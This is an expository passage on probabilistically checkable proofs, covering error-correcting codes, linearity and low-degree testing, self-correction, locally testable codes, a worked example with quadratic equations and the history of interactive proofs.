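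OpenAI and Anthropic refuted both in October 2026. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time of the new algorithms as 2^O(n·log log n/√log n). If we ignore the hidden constant and take logarithms to base 2, the exponent is about 0.97n for a million variables. It falls to two thirds of n only when n reaches 2^100, a number with 31 digits. The algorithms are therefore very far from polynomial time. The NP-hardness results for cliques, Max-3SAT, unique games and colouring still hold, because their reductions do not depend on the exact time that 3-SAT requires.

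Lower bounds on running time that assumed ETH or Gap-ETH lose their support. Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with a weaker hypothesis from 1990, equivalent to assuming that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict it. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm running in 2^(m^(1−ε)) steps can tell satisfiable formulas with m clauses from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a certain constant fraction of the clauses. The argument needs a PCP that is only slightly longer than the original proof. Dinur's version multiplies the number of clauses only by a power of log m, which is too small to change the form of the bound. A reduction that squared the number of clauses would give a lower bound of only about 2^√m.

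The change matters more for problems without a good NP-hardness result. In Densest k-Subgraph, the task is to choose k vertices of a graph with as many edges among them as possible. Manurangsi (2016), in *Almost-Polynomial Ratio Almost-ETH-Hardness of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph*, notes that nobody has proved it NP-hard to approximate within even a constant factor, so the evidence for its hardness rests on other assumptions. His reduction resembles the clique construction of 1991. The vertices are assignments to small groups of variables, and an edge joins two assignments if they agree and together violate no clause. The original paper relied on ETH and Gap-ETH. In a revision dated 28 October 2026, Manurangsi switched to the weaker hypothesis and obtained a slightly weaker result, which excludes polynomial-time approximation within a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−ε)), still larger than any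 fixed power of log n for large n.

Some exact bounds have no replacement yet. The Euclidean Steiner tree problem asks for the shortest network that connects n given points in d-dimensional space, with extra junctions allowed. Known algorithms can come within a factor of 1 + ε of the shortest length, but their running time grows as ε shrinks. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) proves lower bounds on that growth that would have matched the known algorithms under Gap-ETH but are only nearly tight under the weaker hypothesis. Researchers disagree about whether even that hypothesis is reasonable, and they don't yet know whether any assumption compatible with the new 3-SAT algorithms would restore the exact match.

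## Encoding the proof so that a single error spreads

The Cook–Levin reduction leaves no constant gap, because a cheating prover can confine its error to a single clause. PCP constructions prevent this with error-correcting codes. These codes represent each message by a longer string, called a codeword, so that any two codewords differ in many positions. Engineers use them to protect data against random noise, but in a PCP the prover chooses the errors.

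### Distance in the Hadamard code

The Hadamard code turns a k-bit message into a codeword of 2^k bits, one for each k-bit string x. The bit for x is the sum, modulo 2, of the message bits at the positions where x has a 1 (0 if the sum is even, 1 if it is odd). For the message 101, the string 110 selects the first two bits, 1 and 0, so the codeword bit for 110 is 1.

| Position x | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
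|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeword of 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Codeword of 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two messages differ in one bit, and their codewords differ in four of the eight positions. Any two different Hadamard codewords of the same length differ in exactly half of their positions. If two messages differ in their i-th bit, we can pair the positions so that both positions in a pair select the same bits, except that only one selects bit i. Moving from one position to its partner changes the sum only for the message whose i-th bit is 1, so the codewords agree at one position of each pair and differ at the other.

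Trevisan (2004) states in *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* that a code can correct e errors if and only if any two codewords differ in at least 2e + 1 positions. Any two Hadamard codewords differ in half their positions, so a string that differs from one of them in fewer than a quarter of its positions determines a single message.

The code is far too long for large witnesses. A 20-bit message needs 1,048,576 positions, and an assignment to 250,000 variables needs a number of positions that is 75,258 digits long.

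### Low-degree polynomials

Polynomials give much shorter codes. The Reed–Solomon code treats the symbols of a message as the coefficients of a polynomial and encodes the message as a list of the polynomial's values. The symbols and values belong to a finite field F, which is a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, such as the remainders modulo a prime. Modulo 7, for example, the message (1, 2) becomes the polynomial 1 + 2x, whose values at x = 0, 1, …, 6 are 1, 3, 5, 0, 2, 4, 6. If the second symbol changes to 3, the polynomial becomes 1 + 3x, with values 1, 4, 0, 3, 6, 2, 5, so six of the seven values change. In general, two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, because their difference has at most d roots.

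The Reed–Muller code encodes a polynomial in m variables as the list of its values at all |F|^m points. If the total degree (the largest sum of exponents in any term) is at most d, and d is less than |F|, two different polynomials agree on at most a fraction d/|F| of the points. This is because we can divide the space into parallel lines in a direction where the highest-degree part of their difference is not zero. On each line the difference is a non-zero polynomial in one variable with degree at most d, so it is zero at no more than d of the line's |F| points.

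Suppose a witness has a million bits. We can place them on a 100 × 100 × 100 grid and, working modulo the prime 2,971, find the polynomial in three variables, of degree at most 99 in each, that takes those values on the grid. The codeword lists the polynomial's values at all 2,971³ points, about 26 billion. Two different polynomials of this kind agree on less than 10% of the points because their total degree is at most 297, so changing one bit of the witness changes more than 90% of the codeword.

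### The linearity test

The distance between codewords helps only if the prover's string is close to one of them. Only eight of the 256 strings of eight bits are Hadamard codewords, and a cheating prover can write any of the 256. The verifier therefore has to check, by reading a few positions, whether the string is at least close to a codeword.

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found a test for the Hadamard code that reads only three bits. If f(x) is the bit at position x, the codewords are exactly the strings for which f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all positions x and y, where addition is bitwise modulo 2. Functions with this property are called linear. The verifier picks x and y at random, reads f(x), f(y) and f(x + y), and accepts if the equation holds.

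Suppose the prover flips the bit at position 110 in the codeword of 101. Only one bit in eight is wrong, but each run of the test reads three positions, so 18 of the 64 possible pairs (x, y), or 28%, expose the error.

The test always accepts a codeword. If the nearest codeword differs from f in a fraction δ of the positions, the test rejects f with probability at least δ. Fourier analysis, which here means writing f as a combination of codewords, gives a short proof. Let S(x) be 1 where f(x) = 0 and −1 where f(x) = 1, and define χ_a(x) in the same way for the codeword of the message a.

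1. Let c(a) be the average of S(x)·χ_a(x) over all positions. The product is 1 where f agrees with the codeword of a and −1 where it differs, so c(a) is 1 minus twice the fraction of positions where they differ. No c(a) can exceed 1 − 2δ.
2. Two different codewords differ in exactly half of their positions, so the average of χ_a(x)·χ_b(x) is 0 whenever a ≠ b. There are as many functions χ_a as positions, so S(x) equals the sum of c(a)·χ_a(x) over all a. The squares c(a)² add up to the average of S(x)², which is 1.
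3. The product S(x)·S(y)·S(x + y) is 1 when the test accepts and −1 when it rejects, so its average is 1 minus twice the rejection probability. Replace each S by its sum from step 2 and multiply out. Since χ_a(x + y) = χ_a(x)·χ_a(y), every term averages to 0 unless it uses the same message three times. What remains is the sum of c(a)³.
4. That sum is at most the largest c(a) times the sum of the squares, so it is at most 1 − 2δ. The rejection probability is therefore at least δ.

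This bound can be improved. Goldreich (2013), in the survey *Short Locally Testable Codes and Proofs*, gives the exact minimum probability that one run rejects the string, which is 3δ − 6δ² for δ up to 5/16. For a string 10% away from the code this is 24%, so 17 runs, reading at most 51 bits, catch it with 99% probability. A string farther from the code can be harder to catch, since the minimum is 37.5% at a distance of 1/4 but 35.2% at 5/16.

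### Testing low degree along random lines

The corresponding test for Reed–Muller codes uses lines. A line consists of the points a + t·b, where a and b are fixed points and t runs through the field. Along any line, a polynomial of total degree d becomes a polynomial in t of degree at most d. Conversely, if a function has degree at most d along every line and the field is large enough, the whole function is a polynomial of degree at most d.

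In one common version, the prover supplies the table of values f and, for every line, a polynomial of degree at most d that should describe f on that line. The verifier picks a random line and a random point on it, and checks that the line's polynomial gives the same value there as the table. The prover's best choice for each line is the polynomial that matches f at the most points, so the rejection probability depends on how closely these polynomials match f. If the field is larger than d by some constant factor, the average mismatch on a line is at least a constant times the distance from f to the nearest polynomial of degree d. Proving this is much harder than proving the linearity test works, because the proof has to show that polynomials that fit most lines separately also fit together into one polynomial on the whole space.

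The verifier makes only two queries, but one of the answers is long. In the example with a million bits, a line's polynomial has 298 coefficients of 12 bits each, so the verifier reads 3,588 bits in total, which is still far fewer than the witness contains.

The table of lines also has about 78 trillion entries, many more than the table of values. In *Locally Testable Codes and PCPs of Almost-Linear Length*, Goldreich and Sudan showed that a random selection of about log |F| times as many lines as points is almost always enough.

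Later versions also use fewer points. Dikstein, Oppenheim and Valentiner-Branth (2026), in *Polynomial Swap Coboundary Expansion with Applications to LTCs and PCPs*, describe a test of this kind in which a table that passes with probability 1 − ε must differ from some codeword on at most a constant times ε fraction of the positions. The analysis of that test does not cover tables that pass less than 80% of the time. Their own theorem concerns the geometry behind a modified version of the code. It is a key ingredient in forthcoming work showing that, for any ε > 0, a table that passes with probability ε must agree with some codeword on a fraction of the positions that is at least a fixed power of ε.

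### Reading through random positions

A string that usually passes these tests is close to a codeword, but the few wrong positions may be exactly the ones the verifier needs. The verifier therefore never reads the positions it needs directly, and instead uses a procedure called self-correction. To find the value at position c of a Hadamard codeword, it picks a random position r, reads the bits at r and r + c, and adds them. In a true codeword, the sum is always the bit at c. Each position read is uniformly random on its own, so if a fraction δ of the string is wrong, both bits are right with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

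The procedure works even for a position that the prover has altered. In the damaged codeword above, with its error at 110, the verifier gets the correct bit for that position unless r is 000 or 110, so it succeeds for six of the eight choices of r. Repeating the procedure and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of a mistake to as little as we like.

The verifier can therefore find any sum of witness bits with two queries. For example, to check whether the first, fifth and ninth bits add up to an odd number, it looks up the position that selects those three bits. The Hadamard code also helps with quadratic equations, for which the prover encodes the products of pairs of witness bits.

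To find a polynomial's value at a point, the verifier can pick a random line through that point, read the values at d + 1 other points on the line, and work out the polynomial that fits them. This takes 298 reads in the example, and all of them must be right. With the table of lines, two queries are enough. The verifier reads the polynomial listed for a random line through the point and checks it against the table of values at another random point on that line. A polynomial that gives the wrong value agrees with the true one at no more than 297 of the 2,970 other points on the line, so if 1% of the table of values is wrong, the verifier accepts a wrong value with probability at most about 11%.

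Trevisan traces self-correction to work on program testing in the late 1980s. Researchers wanted to use a program that might contain errors. They would first test that it was right on most inputs, then combine its answers on random inputs to get the right answer on any given input.

### Locally testable codes

A code is locally testable if some tester that reads a constant number q of positions always accepts codewords and rejects every other string with probability at least μ times its distance from the code, for some constant μ > 0. The Hadamard code meets this definition with q = 3 and μ = 1. But it encodes a k-bit message as 2^k bits, so its rate, the message length divided by the codeword length, is k/2^k, which quickly approaches zero as k grows.

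Random codes, by contrast, have constant rate and distance with high probability, but any tester must read a number of positions proportional to their length. The reason is easiest to see in expander codes, which place bits on the edges of a well-connected graph and require the bits around each vertex to satisfy a fixed condition. Dinur, Evra and colleagues (2021), in *Locally Testable Codes with constant rate, distance, and locality*, explain that a string can violate only one of these conditions and still be far from every codeword, which no tester with few queries can detect.

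A testable code therefore needs redundant conditions. For example, if every row and every column in a square grid of bits must have an even sum, no condition can fail alone. When all the columns and all but one of the rows have even sums, the last row must have one too, because the rows and the columns add up to the same total.

For a long time, redundancy seemed to require a low rate. Dinur's 2005 proof of the PCP theorem also produced testable codes whose codewords are longer than a message of length k by a factor of only a power of log k. In comments on the 2021 paper, Goldreich writes that researchers began to ask about a constant rate only after this result, since even Dinur's rate had seemed out of reach before. Experts changed their minds several times about whether constant-rate testable codes were likely to exist, and Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that many had expected no one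 would ever achieve the ideal form.

In November 2021, Dinur and colleagues built a locally testable code with constant rate, distance and locality from a graph that also has squares. The graph's vertices are the elements of a finite group, and its edges come from two fixed sets of elements, A and B. Each vertex g is joined to ag for every a in A, and to gb for every b in B. Multiplying by a on the left and b on the right gives agb in either order, so g, ag, agb and gb form the corners of a square. The code places one bit on each square. The squares that meet at a vertex form a grid with a row for each element of A and a column for each element of B. The bits in every row and column must form a word in a small fixed code. The tester picks a random vertex and reads its grid, whose size stays the same however long the code is.

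Neighbouring vertices share squares, so their grids overlap. The underlying graphs are expanders, in which no large set of vertices is nearly cut off from the rest. Dinur and colleagues use this to show that if a few local changes cannot repair a string, it must fail at a constant fraction of the vertices. Their construction works for every rate below 1, though rates closer to 1 require more queries and give a smaller distance. The *Annals of Mathematics* published it in March 2026 as *Good Locally Testable Codes*. Panteleev and Kalachev independently built codes with the same three properties by a different method, in *Asymptotically Good Quantum and Locally Testable Classical LDPC Codes*.

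The number of queries in both constructions was constant but very large. First and Lazarovici (2025), in *Good Locally Testable Codes with Small Alphabet and Small Query Size*, reduced it to three for binary codes. They started from a code with two queries and a very large alphabet, and wrote each symbol in a short binary code. This usually destroys testability, so they had to choose the short code carefully. Two queries are not enough for binary codes with constant rate and distance, but First and Lazarovici showed that they are enough for any alphabet of three or more symbols.

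In September 2026, Gay and Jeronimo reached the same goal for codes that protect quantum states. *Asymptotically Good Quantum Locally Testable Codes* constructs codes with constant rate and distance whose tests each involve a constant number of quantum bits. The work is partly motivated by the quantum PCP conjecture that even approximating the lowest energy of certain physical systems is hard. But Gay and Jeronimo point out that good codes do not by themselves provide the reductions needed to prove the conjecture.

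### Whether a PCP needs such a code

Known constructions of PCPs use a code to spread every error over the whole proof, and this is a common explanation of why a few queries are enough. The definition of a PCP requires less. Any purported proof of a false claim must fail a large fraction of the checks, but correct proofs of a true claim can be close to one another. For example, if we add a bit that the verifier reads and ignores, two correct proofs of the same claim can differ in only that bit.

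A proof that every PCP for 3-SAT must contain a code would show that P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, the verifier could decide without a proof, in polynomial time, whether a formula is satisfiable, so an empty proof would meet the definition.

Even in PCPs built from codes, the verifier may accept strings that are far from every codeword the honest prover would write. Goldreich and Sudan made this point against a common belief that a PCP verifier is automatically a codeword tester. In the example with a million bits, the honest polynomial P has degree at most 99 in each variable, but the line test checks only that the total degree is at most 297. A prover could add to P the product of (x − h) over the 100 values h that the first coordinate x takes on the grid. The new polynomial passes the line test and agrees with P on the grid, so it encodes the same witness, but it differs from P at about 97%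 of all points. For soundness, it is enough that every string with a high chance of passing can be decoded to a real witness. Goldreich and Sudan turned many known PCPs into testable codes, but this took changes that would be unnatural if the goal were only to check proofs.

A PCP of proximity does lead to testable codes. It is stronger than an ordinary PCP because it shows that a particular string, such as a proposed satisfying assignment, is close to a valid witness, not only that some witness exists. The verifier checks the string with the help of an additional proof, and its reads of both count as queries. If the string has the required property, some additional proof makes the verifier always accept. If the string differs from every string with the property in more than a fraction δ of positions, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1/2, whatever the additional proof.

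Trevisan describes how to turn a PCP of proximity into a testable code:

1. Encode the message with an ordinary code that has a large distance.
2. Write many copies of the codeword, followed by a proof of proximity that it belongs to the code.
3. To test a string, compare random copies at random positions. Then run the proximity verifier, and send each of its queries about the codeword to a randomly chosen copy.

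The copies are necessary because the known proofs of proximity are longer than the codeword. With a single copy, a string could start with a nearly correct codeword and still be far from every valid string because the long proof after it is wrong.

If every PCP could be turned into a PCP of proximity, this construction would show that PCPs require testable codes. Gur, Minzer and colleagues (2025), in *3-Query RLDCs are Strictly Stronger than 3-Query LDCs*, know of no general way to do this, although the two notions look similar. They build their own PCP of proximity from a PCP whose verifier can also decode any position of the witness with two queries. A third query compares the decoded value with the string itself.

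Dinur's proof of the PCP theorem comes closest to avoiding a code for the whole witness. It starts from an ordinary constraint system with a tiny gap and uses expander graphs to raise the gap in rounds. Each round also has to shrink an alphabet that has grown too large, and it does this with error-correcting codes that encode only single symbols, whose size does not depend on the length of the claim. So the prover does not have to begin by encoding the whole witness as a polynomial or a Hadamard codeword. But the same method also yields testable codes, and Gur and colleagues write that arguably every known PCP construction uses error-correcting codes as building blocks.

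## A complete example with a very long proof

The Hadamard code, the linearity test and self-correction are enough to build a whole PCP with a constant number of queries. The proofs are far too long for most purposes, but a reader can follow a small case by hand. The claim is that a system of quadratic equations has a solution, where every variable is 0 or 1 and sums are modulo 2. For example:

x₁x₂ = 1
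x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ = 0

The first equation forces x₁ and x₂ to be 1. The second then becomes x₃ + x₃ = 0, which always holds modulo 2, so the solutions are 110 and 111. If the second equation had a 1 on the right, the system would have no solution. Below, the true claim is that the original system has a solution, and the false claim is that the altered one does.

### Why quadratic equations are enough

The problem is in NP because anyone can check a solution by substituting the values. To show that it is NP-hard, Pich (2015), in *Logical Strength of Complexity Theory and a Formalization of the PCP Theorem*, turns each 3-SAT clause into two equations. The clause (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) gets a new variable y and becomes:

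y = (1 − x₂)(1 − x₃)
(1 − x₁)y = 0

The first equation makes y equal to 1 exactly when x₂ and x₃ are both 0, and the second then requires x₁ to be 1. If a variable appears with "not" in the clause, x replaces 1 − x. A formula with four clauses and four variables, like the first example of 3-SAT, becomes eight equations in eight variables.

These equations contain single variables as well as products. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, we can write x₁ as x₁x₁ and treat every term as a product. *Notes on Complexity Theory* points out that we cannot eliminate the products unless P = NP, because linear systems can be solved in polynomial time.

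### The two tables

An honest prover starts from a solution a and writes two Hadamard codewords. The first, T₁, encodes a, and the second, T₂, encodes the list of all products aᵢ·aⱼ. With three variables, T₁ has 2³ = 8 bits. There are nine products, so T₂ has 2⁹ = 512 bits.

For a = 110, the bit of T₁ at each position is the sum of the first two bits of the position:

| Position | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
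|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each position of T₂ corresponds to a 3 × 3 grid of 0s and 1s. A 1 in row i and column j selects the product aᵢ·aⱼ, and the bit at that position is the sum of the selected products modulo 2. For a = 110, only the four products in the top left 2 × 2 block equal 1, so the bit is 1 when the grid has an odd number of 1s in that block.

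The value of the left side of any quadratic equation is now the bit at a single position. For x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, that position is the grid with 1s in the third column of the first two rows.

### One round of checking

The verifier makes four tests and accepts if all of them pass:

1. **Linearity of T₁.** Run the linearity test on T₁, which takes three queries.
2. **Linearity of T₂.** Do the same for T₂, with another three queries.
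3. **Consistency.** Pick two random strings r and s of three bits each. Form the grid r⊗s, which has a 1 in row i and column j when rᵢ and sⱼ are both 1. Check that T₁(r)·T₁(s) equals the bit of T₂ at r⊗s. The verifier finds that bit by self-correction, reading T₂ at a random grid R and at R + r⊗s and adding the two. This takes four queries.
4. **Equations.** Toss a coin for each equation and add up the equations whose coin shows heads. The result is a single quadratic equation. Find its left side in T₂ by self-correction, and compare it with the right side. This takes two queries.

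The verifier makes 12 queries in total. Mowry and Angirekula (2025), in *Lecture 08*, list a simpler version with 10, which reads T₂ directly in the last two tests. Goldreich (2008), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, explains why only T₂ needs self-correction. The consistency test reads T₁ at r and s, which are already uniformly random, but it reads T₂ at r⊗s, which is not. Only 50 of the 512 grids have the form r⊗s, so a prover could tamper with just those entries of T₂.

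Goldreich also notes that T₂ already contains T₁, because a grid with 1s only on its diagonal adds up terms aᵢ·aᵢ, which equal aᵢ. The separate copy of T₁ is useful because the verifier can read it at uniformly random positions.

An honest proof always passes. The linearity tests accept every codeword, and the consistency test passes because the sum of the aᵢ selected by r, times the sum of the aⱼ selected by s, equals the sum of the products aᵢ·aⱼ selected by r⊗s. For r = 101 and s = 011, T₁(r) and T₁(s) are both 1, so their product is 1. The grid r⊗s selects a₁a₂, a₁a₃, a₃a₂ and a₃a₃, which are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so T₂ also gives 1. If both coins in the last test show heads, the combined equation is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ = 1, and T₂ again gives 1.

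### How often each test rejects

The earlier analysis of the linearity test showed that a table fails the test with probability at least δ if it differs from every codeword in at least a fraction δ of its positions. For the other two tests, we first assume that both tables are exact codewords, with T₁ encoding a and T₂ encoding some grid W. Both bounds use the fact that if a list of bits contains at least one 1, a random selection from it has an odd number of 1s with probability exactly 1/2. The same fact gives the Hadamard code its distance.

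Suppose W differs from the grid of true products aᵢ·aⱼ. Let D be the difference between the two grids modulo 2, so D contains at least one 1. The consistency test rejects when r⊗s selects an odd number of the 1s in D. Adding the rows of D that r selects, modulo 2, gives a single row. In any column where D contains a 1, this row has a 1 for half of all strings r, so the row is non-zero with probability at least 1/2. When it is non-zero, s selects an odd number of its 1s with probability 1/2. The test therefore rejects with probability at least 1/4.

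If *W* is the correct grid of products but *a* violates some equation, the combined equation fails when the coins select an odd number of violated equations. The test therefore rejects with probability exactly 1/2, regardless of how many equations there are or how many *a* violates.

*The PCP Theorem in Lean*, a plan for a formal proof, derives the same bounds for any finite field F. An inconsistent pair passes with probability at most (2|F| − 1)/|F|², and a violated system passes with probability at most 1/|F|. For a field of 256 elements, these bounds are about 0.8% and 0.4%, but the larger field requires a larger alphabet and much longer tables.

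Real tables may contain errors, so we choose a cutoff δ below 1/4. If either table is farther than δ from every codeword, its linearity test rejects with probability at least δ. If both are within δ of a codeword, each has a unique nearest codeword, and each bit the last two tests read is wrong with probability at most δ. The consistency test reads four bits, so it rejects an inconsistent pair with probability at least 1/4 − 4δ. The equation test reads two, so it rejects a violated system with probability at least 1/2 − 2δ. At δ = 1/20 all three bounds are at least 1/20, so a round rejects any false proof with probability at least 5%.

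Using the linearity test's exact minimum rejection probability, 3δ − 6δ², we can set the cutoff at 3.7% and raise the guaranteed rejection probability to about 10% per round. Seven rounds (84 queries) then bring the soundness error below 1/2, and 43 rounds (516 queries) bring it below 1%. These numbers hold for any number of variables. Other authors choose different constants. Pich proves a rejection probability of about 1/64 for a similar round. Arora and Barak repeat the individual tests within a single run, and their verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 0.8.

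### Three ways to cheat

Now take the false claim:

x₁x₂ = 1
x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ = 1

**A wrong solution.** The prover could write perfect tables for 110, which satisfies the first equation and violates the second. These tables always pass the linearity and consistency tests. The last test has four equally likely cases. The tables pass if the verifier selects neither equation or only the first. If it selects only the second, T₂ gives 0 where the equation requires 1. If it selects both, T₂ gives 1, but the right sides add up to 1 + 1 = 0. The test therefore rejects half the time. The assignment 000 violates both equations, but its tables are also rejected half the time, because the two errors cancel when both equations are selected.

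**Mismatched tables.** The prover could instead keep T₁ for 110 and choose a second table that fits the equations. It changes the entry for a₁a₃ from 0 to 1 and writes the Hadamard codeword of this grid:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both equations now hold according to T₂, and both tables are codewords, so only the consistency test can fail. It fails when r⊗s selects the altered cell, which requires r₁ = 1 and s₃ = 1 and happens for 16 of the 64 pairs, or 1/4. For example, if r = 100 and s = 001, then T₁(r) = 1 and T₁(s) = 0, so their product is 0, but T₂(r⊗s) = 1.

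The altered grid has 1 for a₁a₃ but 0 for a₃a₁, which looks suspicious. Changing both entries would remove the mismatch but make detection more likely, since the test would then fail for 24 of the 64 pairs.

The prover could also write perfect tables for 110 and flip two bits of T₂, at the positions for the second equation and for the sum of both equations. If the verifier read those positions directly, the equation test would never fail. With self-correction, the verifier recovers the original value of a flipped bit for 508 of the 512 choices of R, so the flips almost never help the prover.

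The table gives each test's exact probability of rejecting these proofs.

| Purported proof | Linearity of T₂ | Consistency | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tables for 110 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| T₂ with a₁a₃ changed | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| Tables for 110 with two bits of T₂ flipped | 1.2% | 0.6% | 49.6% |

The linearity test matters most when T₂ is far from every codeword, because self-correction then has no codeword to recover. For example, if the prover fills T₂ with random bits, the test rejects about half the time.

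### The price in length and randomness

With n variables, T₂ has 2^(n²) bits. The four-clause formula gave eight variables, so its proof of satisfiability needs 2⁶⁴ bits for T₂, about 18 quintillion, although its ordinary witness has only four bits. With 100 variables, T₂ has 2^10,000 bits, a number with 3,011 digits.

The verifier still runs in polynomial time, because it only has to write down the positions it reads, and a position in that table is a string of 10,000 bits. But it needs many more coins than the PCP theorem allows. If every test uses fresh coins, a round with n variables and m equations takes 4n² + 4n + m tosses, which is 50 for the small example and 40,500 for 100 equations in 100 variables. Sharing coins between tests would reduce this number, but picking even one random position in T₂ takes 10,000 tosses. Writing down a system of 100 equations in 100 variables takes about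 505,000 bits. The base 2 logarithm of 505,000 is about 19, so a verifier with logarithmically many coins would toss some fixed multiple of 19.

The verifier also saves no reading at this size. The solution has 100 bits, but reducing the error below 1% takes 516 queries. At this error bound, the verifier reads fewer bits than the solution contains only when the system has more than 516 variables.

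Proofs of exponential length can do much more than this. Arora and Barak give an example with a single query, for the claim that two graphs with n vertices are not relabelled copies of each other. The proof has one bit for every possible graph on n vertices, indicating which of the two it is a copy of. The verifier picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles its labels and looks up the bit for the shuffled graph. If the claim is true, the bit in a correct proof always matches the verifier's pick. If the claim is false, the shuffled graph carries no information about which graph the verifier picked, so the bit matches only half the time, whatever the proof contains. More generally, polynomially many coin flips and a constant number of queries are enough for every question in NEXP, a class that allows witnesses of exponential length.

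Recent work has reduced the number of coins. In *Proving the PCP Theorem with 1.5 proof compositions*, Goldreich (2025) credits Amireddy and colleagues with the first simple constant-query PCP that uses only about n^α coins, where n is the length of the claim and α > 0 is any fixed constant. Goldreich then gives another, in which the prover encodes polynomials and writes their values in the Hadamard code. An extra table holds products of three bits at a time, and the verifier checks it with a test much like the consistency test above. For a claim of a million bits and α = 1/4, n^α is about 32, compared with a trillion for n². The proofs are still longer than any polynomial in n, because n^α eventually exceeds every multiple of log n.

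The quadratic construction remains useful because its length depends only on the size of the claim being checked. If a piece of a larger proof involves k variables, its second table has 2^(k²) bits, which is at most n when k is at most the square root of log₂ n. For n = 2³⁶, about 69 billion, this allows six variables. The original proof of the PCP theorem uses the construction as its innermost layer, where the size of the remaining claims is a fixed power of log log n. For large enough n, this is below the square root of log n, so both the tables and the number of extra coins stay within the theorem's limits. Dinur's proof applies the construction to claims of constant size, so the tables also have constant size. The 2026 proof by Amireddy and colleagues needs no separate inner PCP, but it still writes strings of about log log n bits in a code of exponential length.

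## The algebraic construction of 1992 and how it was reached

In the original proof of the PCP theorem, the layers around the quadratic construction come from a second PCP with the opposite strengths. Its proofs have polynomial length, but the verifier reads a power of log n bits. Most of the ideas behind it came from research on conversations between a prover and a verifier.

### From conversations to written proofs

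In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in one paper, and László Babai independently introduced them in another. In an interactive proof, a verifier that tosses coins questions a prover with unlimited computing power, and the prover can adapt each answer to the earlier questions. According to O'Donnell's *A history of the PCP Theorem*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff reportedly had drafts by 1982, and conferences rejected their paper three times.

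In 1988 Michael Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson let the verifier question several provers who cannot communicate with each other. The same year, Lance Fortnow, John Rompel and Michael Sipser showed that this is equivalent to checking a fixed written proof. To imitate a written proof with two provers, the verifier asks the first prover for every entry it needs, then asks the second prover for one of those entries, chosen at random. The second prover hears only that question, so its possible answers form a fixed table. If the verifier asks for 100 entries and the first prover departs from the table on even one of them, the verifier detects this with probability at least 1/100, and it can raise that probability by repeating the whole procedure many times.

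Few people expected these systems to be very powerful. Babai writes in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* that interactive proofs had looked like a slight randomised extension of NP. Some evidence also suggested that they could not even prove a formula unsatisfiable. In 1988 Fortnow and Sipser showed that no argument treating computations as black boxes could produce such proofs, and the same was true with several provers.

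### The algebraic method

On 27 November 1989 Noam Nisan e-mailed colleagues a proof system for the permanent that used several provers. The permanent is a sum like the determinant but without the minus signs, and computing it is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. On 13 December Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Nisan announced a protocol that needed only one prover.

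Their method also works directly on formulas, after a step called arithmetisation turns them into polynomials. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, and "and" becomes multiplication. The formula "x₁ or x₂" becomes 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), or x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. This polynomial equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so adding its values over all four assignments gives the number that satisfy the formula, which is 3. The verifier can also substitute numbers other than 0 and 1, which is how it detects false claims.

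Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 4, and all arithmetic is modulo 101:

1. The verifier asks for the polynomial in x₁ that results from adding up over x₂ alone. The true one is x₁ + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. To support its claim, the prover has to send a different one, such as 2x₁ + 1, whose values add up to 4.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x₁, say 5. The prover's polynomial gives 11 and the true one gives 6. The prover must now defend another false claim, that the sum over x₂ is 11 when x₁ = 5.
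3. The verifier asks for the polynomial in x₂. The true one is 5 − 4x₂, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, so the prover sends something else, such as 5 + x₂.
4. The verifier picks x₂ = 7, for which the prover's polynomial gives 12. It then substitutes 5 and 7 into the formula's own polynomial, gets −23, which is 78 modulo 101, and rejects.

Two different polynomials of degree 1 agree on at most one of the 101 values, so over the two rounds a false claim goes undetected with probability at most 2/101. For a polynomial in k variables over a field F, with degree at most d in each variable, the bound is kd/|F|. This sum-check protocol takes k rounds to check a sum with 2^k terms. A prover can use it to show that a formula is unsatisfiable by proving that the number of satisfying assignments is 0.

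On 26 December Adi Shamir announced that interactive proofs cover every question a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers already knew that interactive proofs could not cover more. The formulas for such questions contain many "for all" conditions, each of which doubles the polynomial's degree. Shamir renamed variables so that none passes through more than two such conditions.

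On 17 January 1990, Babai, Fortnow and Lund announced that several provers can prove every claim that has an exponentially long witness. *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* treats the witness as a function that gives the bit at each address, and extends it to a polynomial with degree 1 in each variable. The sum-check protocol then reduces the question to a few values of this polynomial. The provers might use a function that is far from any such polynomial, so the paper also introduced a test for this. The verifier needed to read only polynomially many bits of an exponentially long proof.

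### From exponential witnesses to ordinary ones

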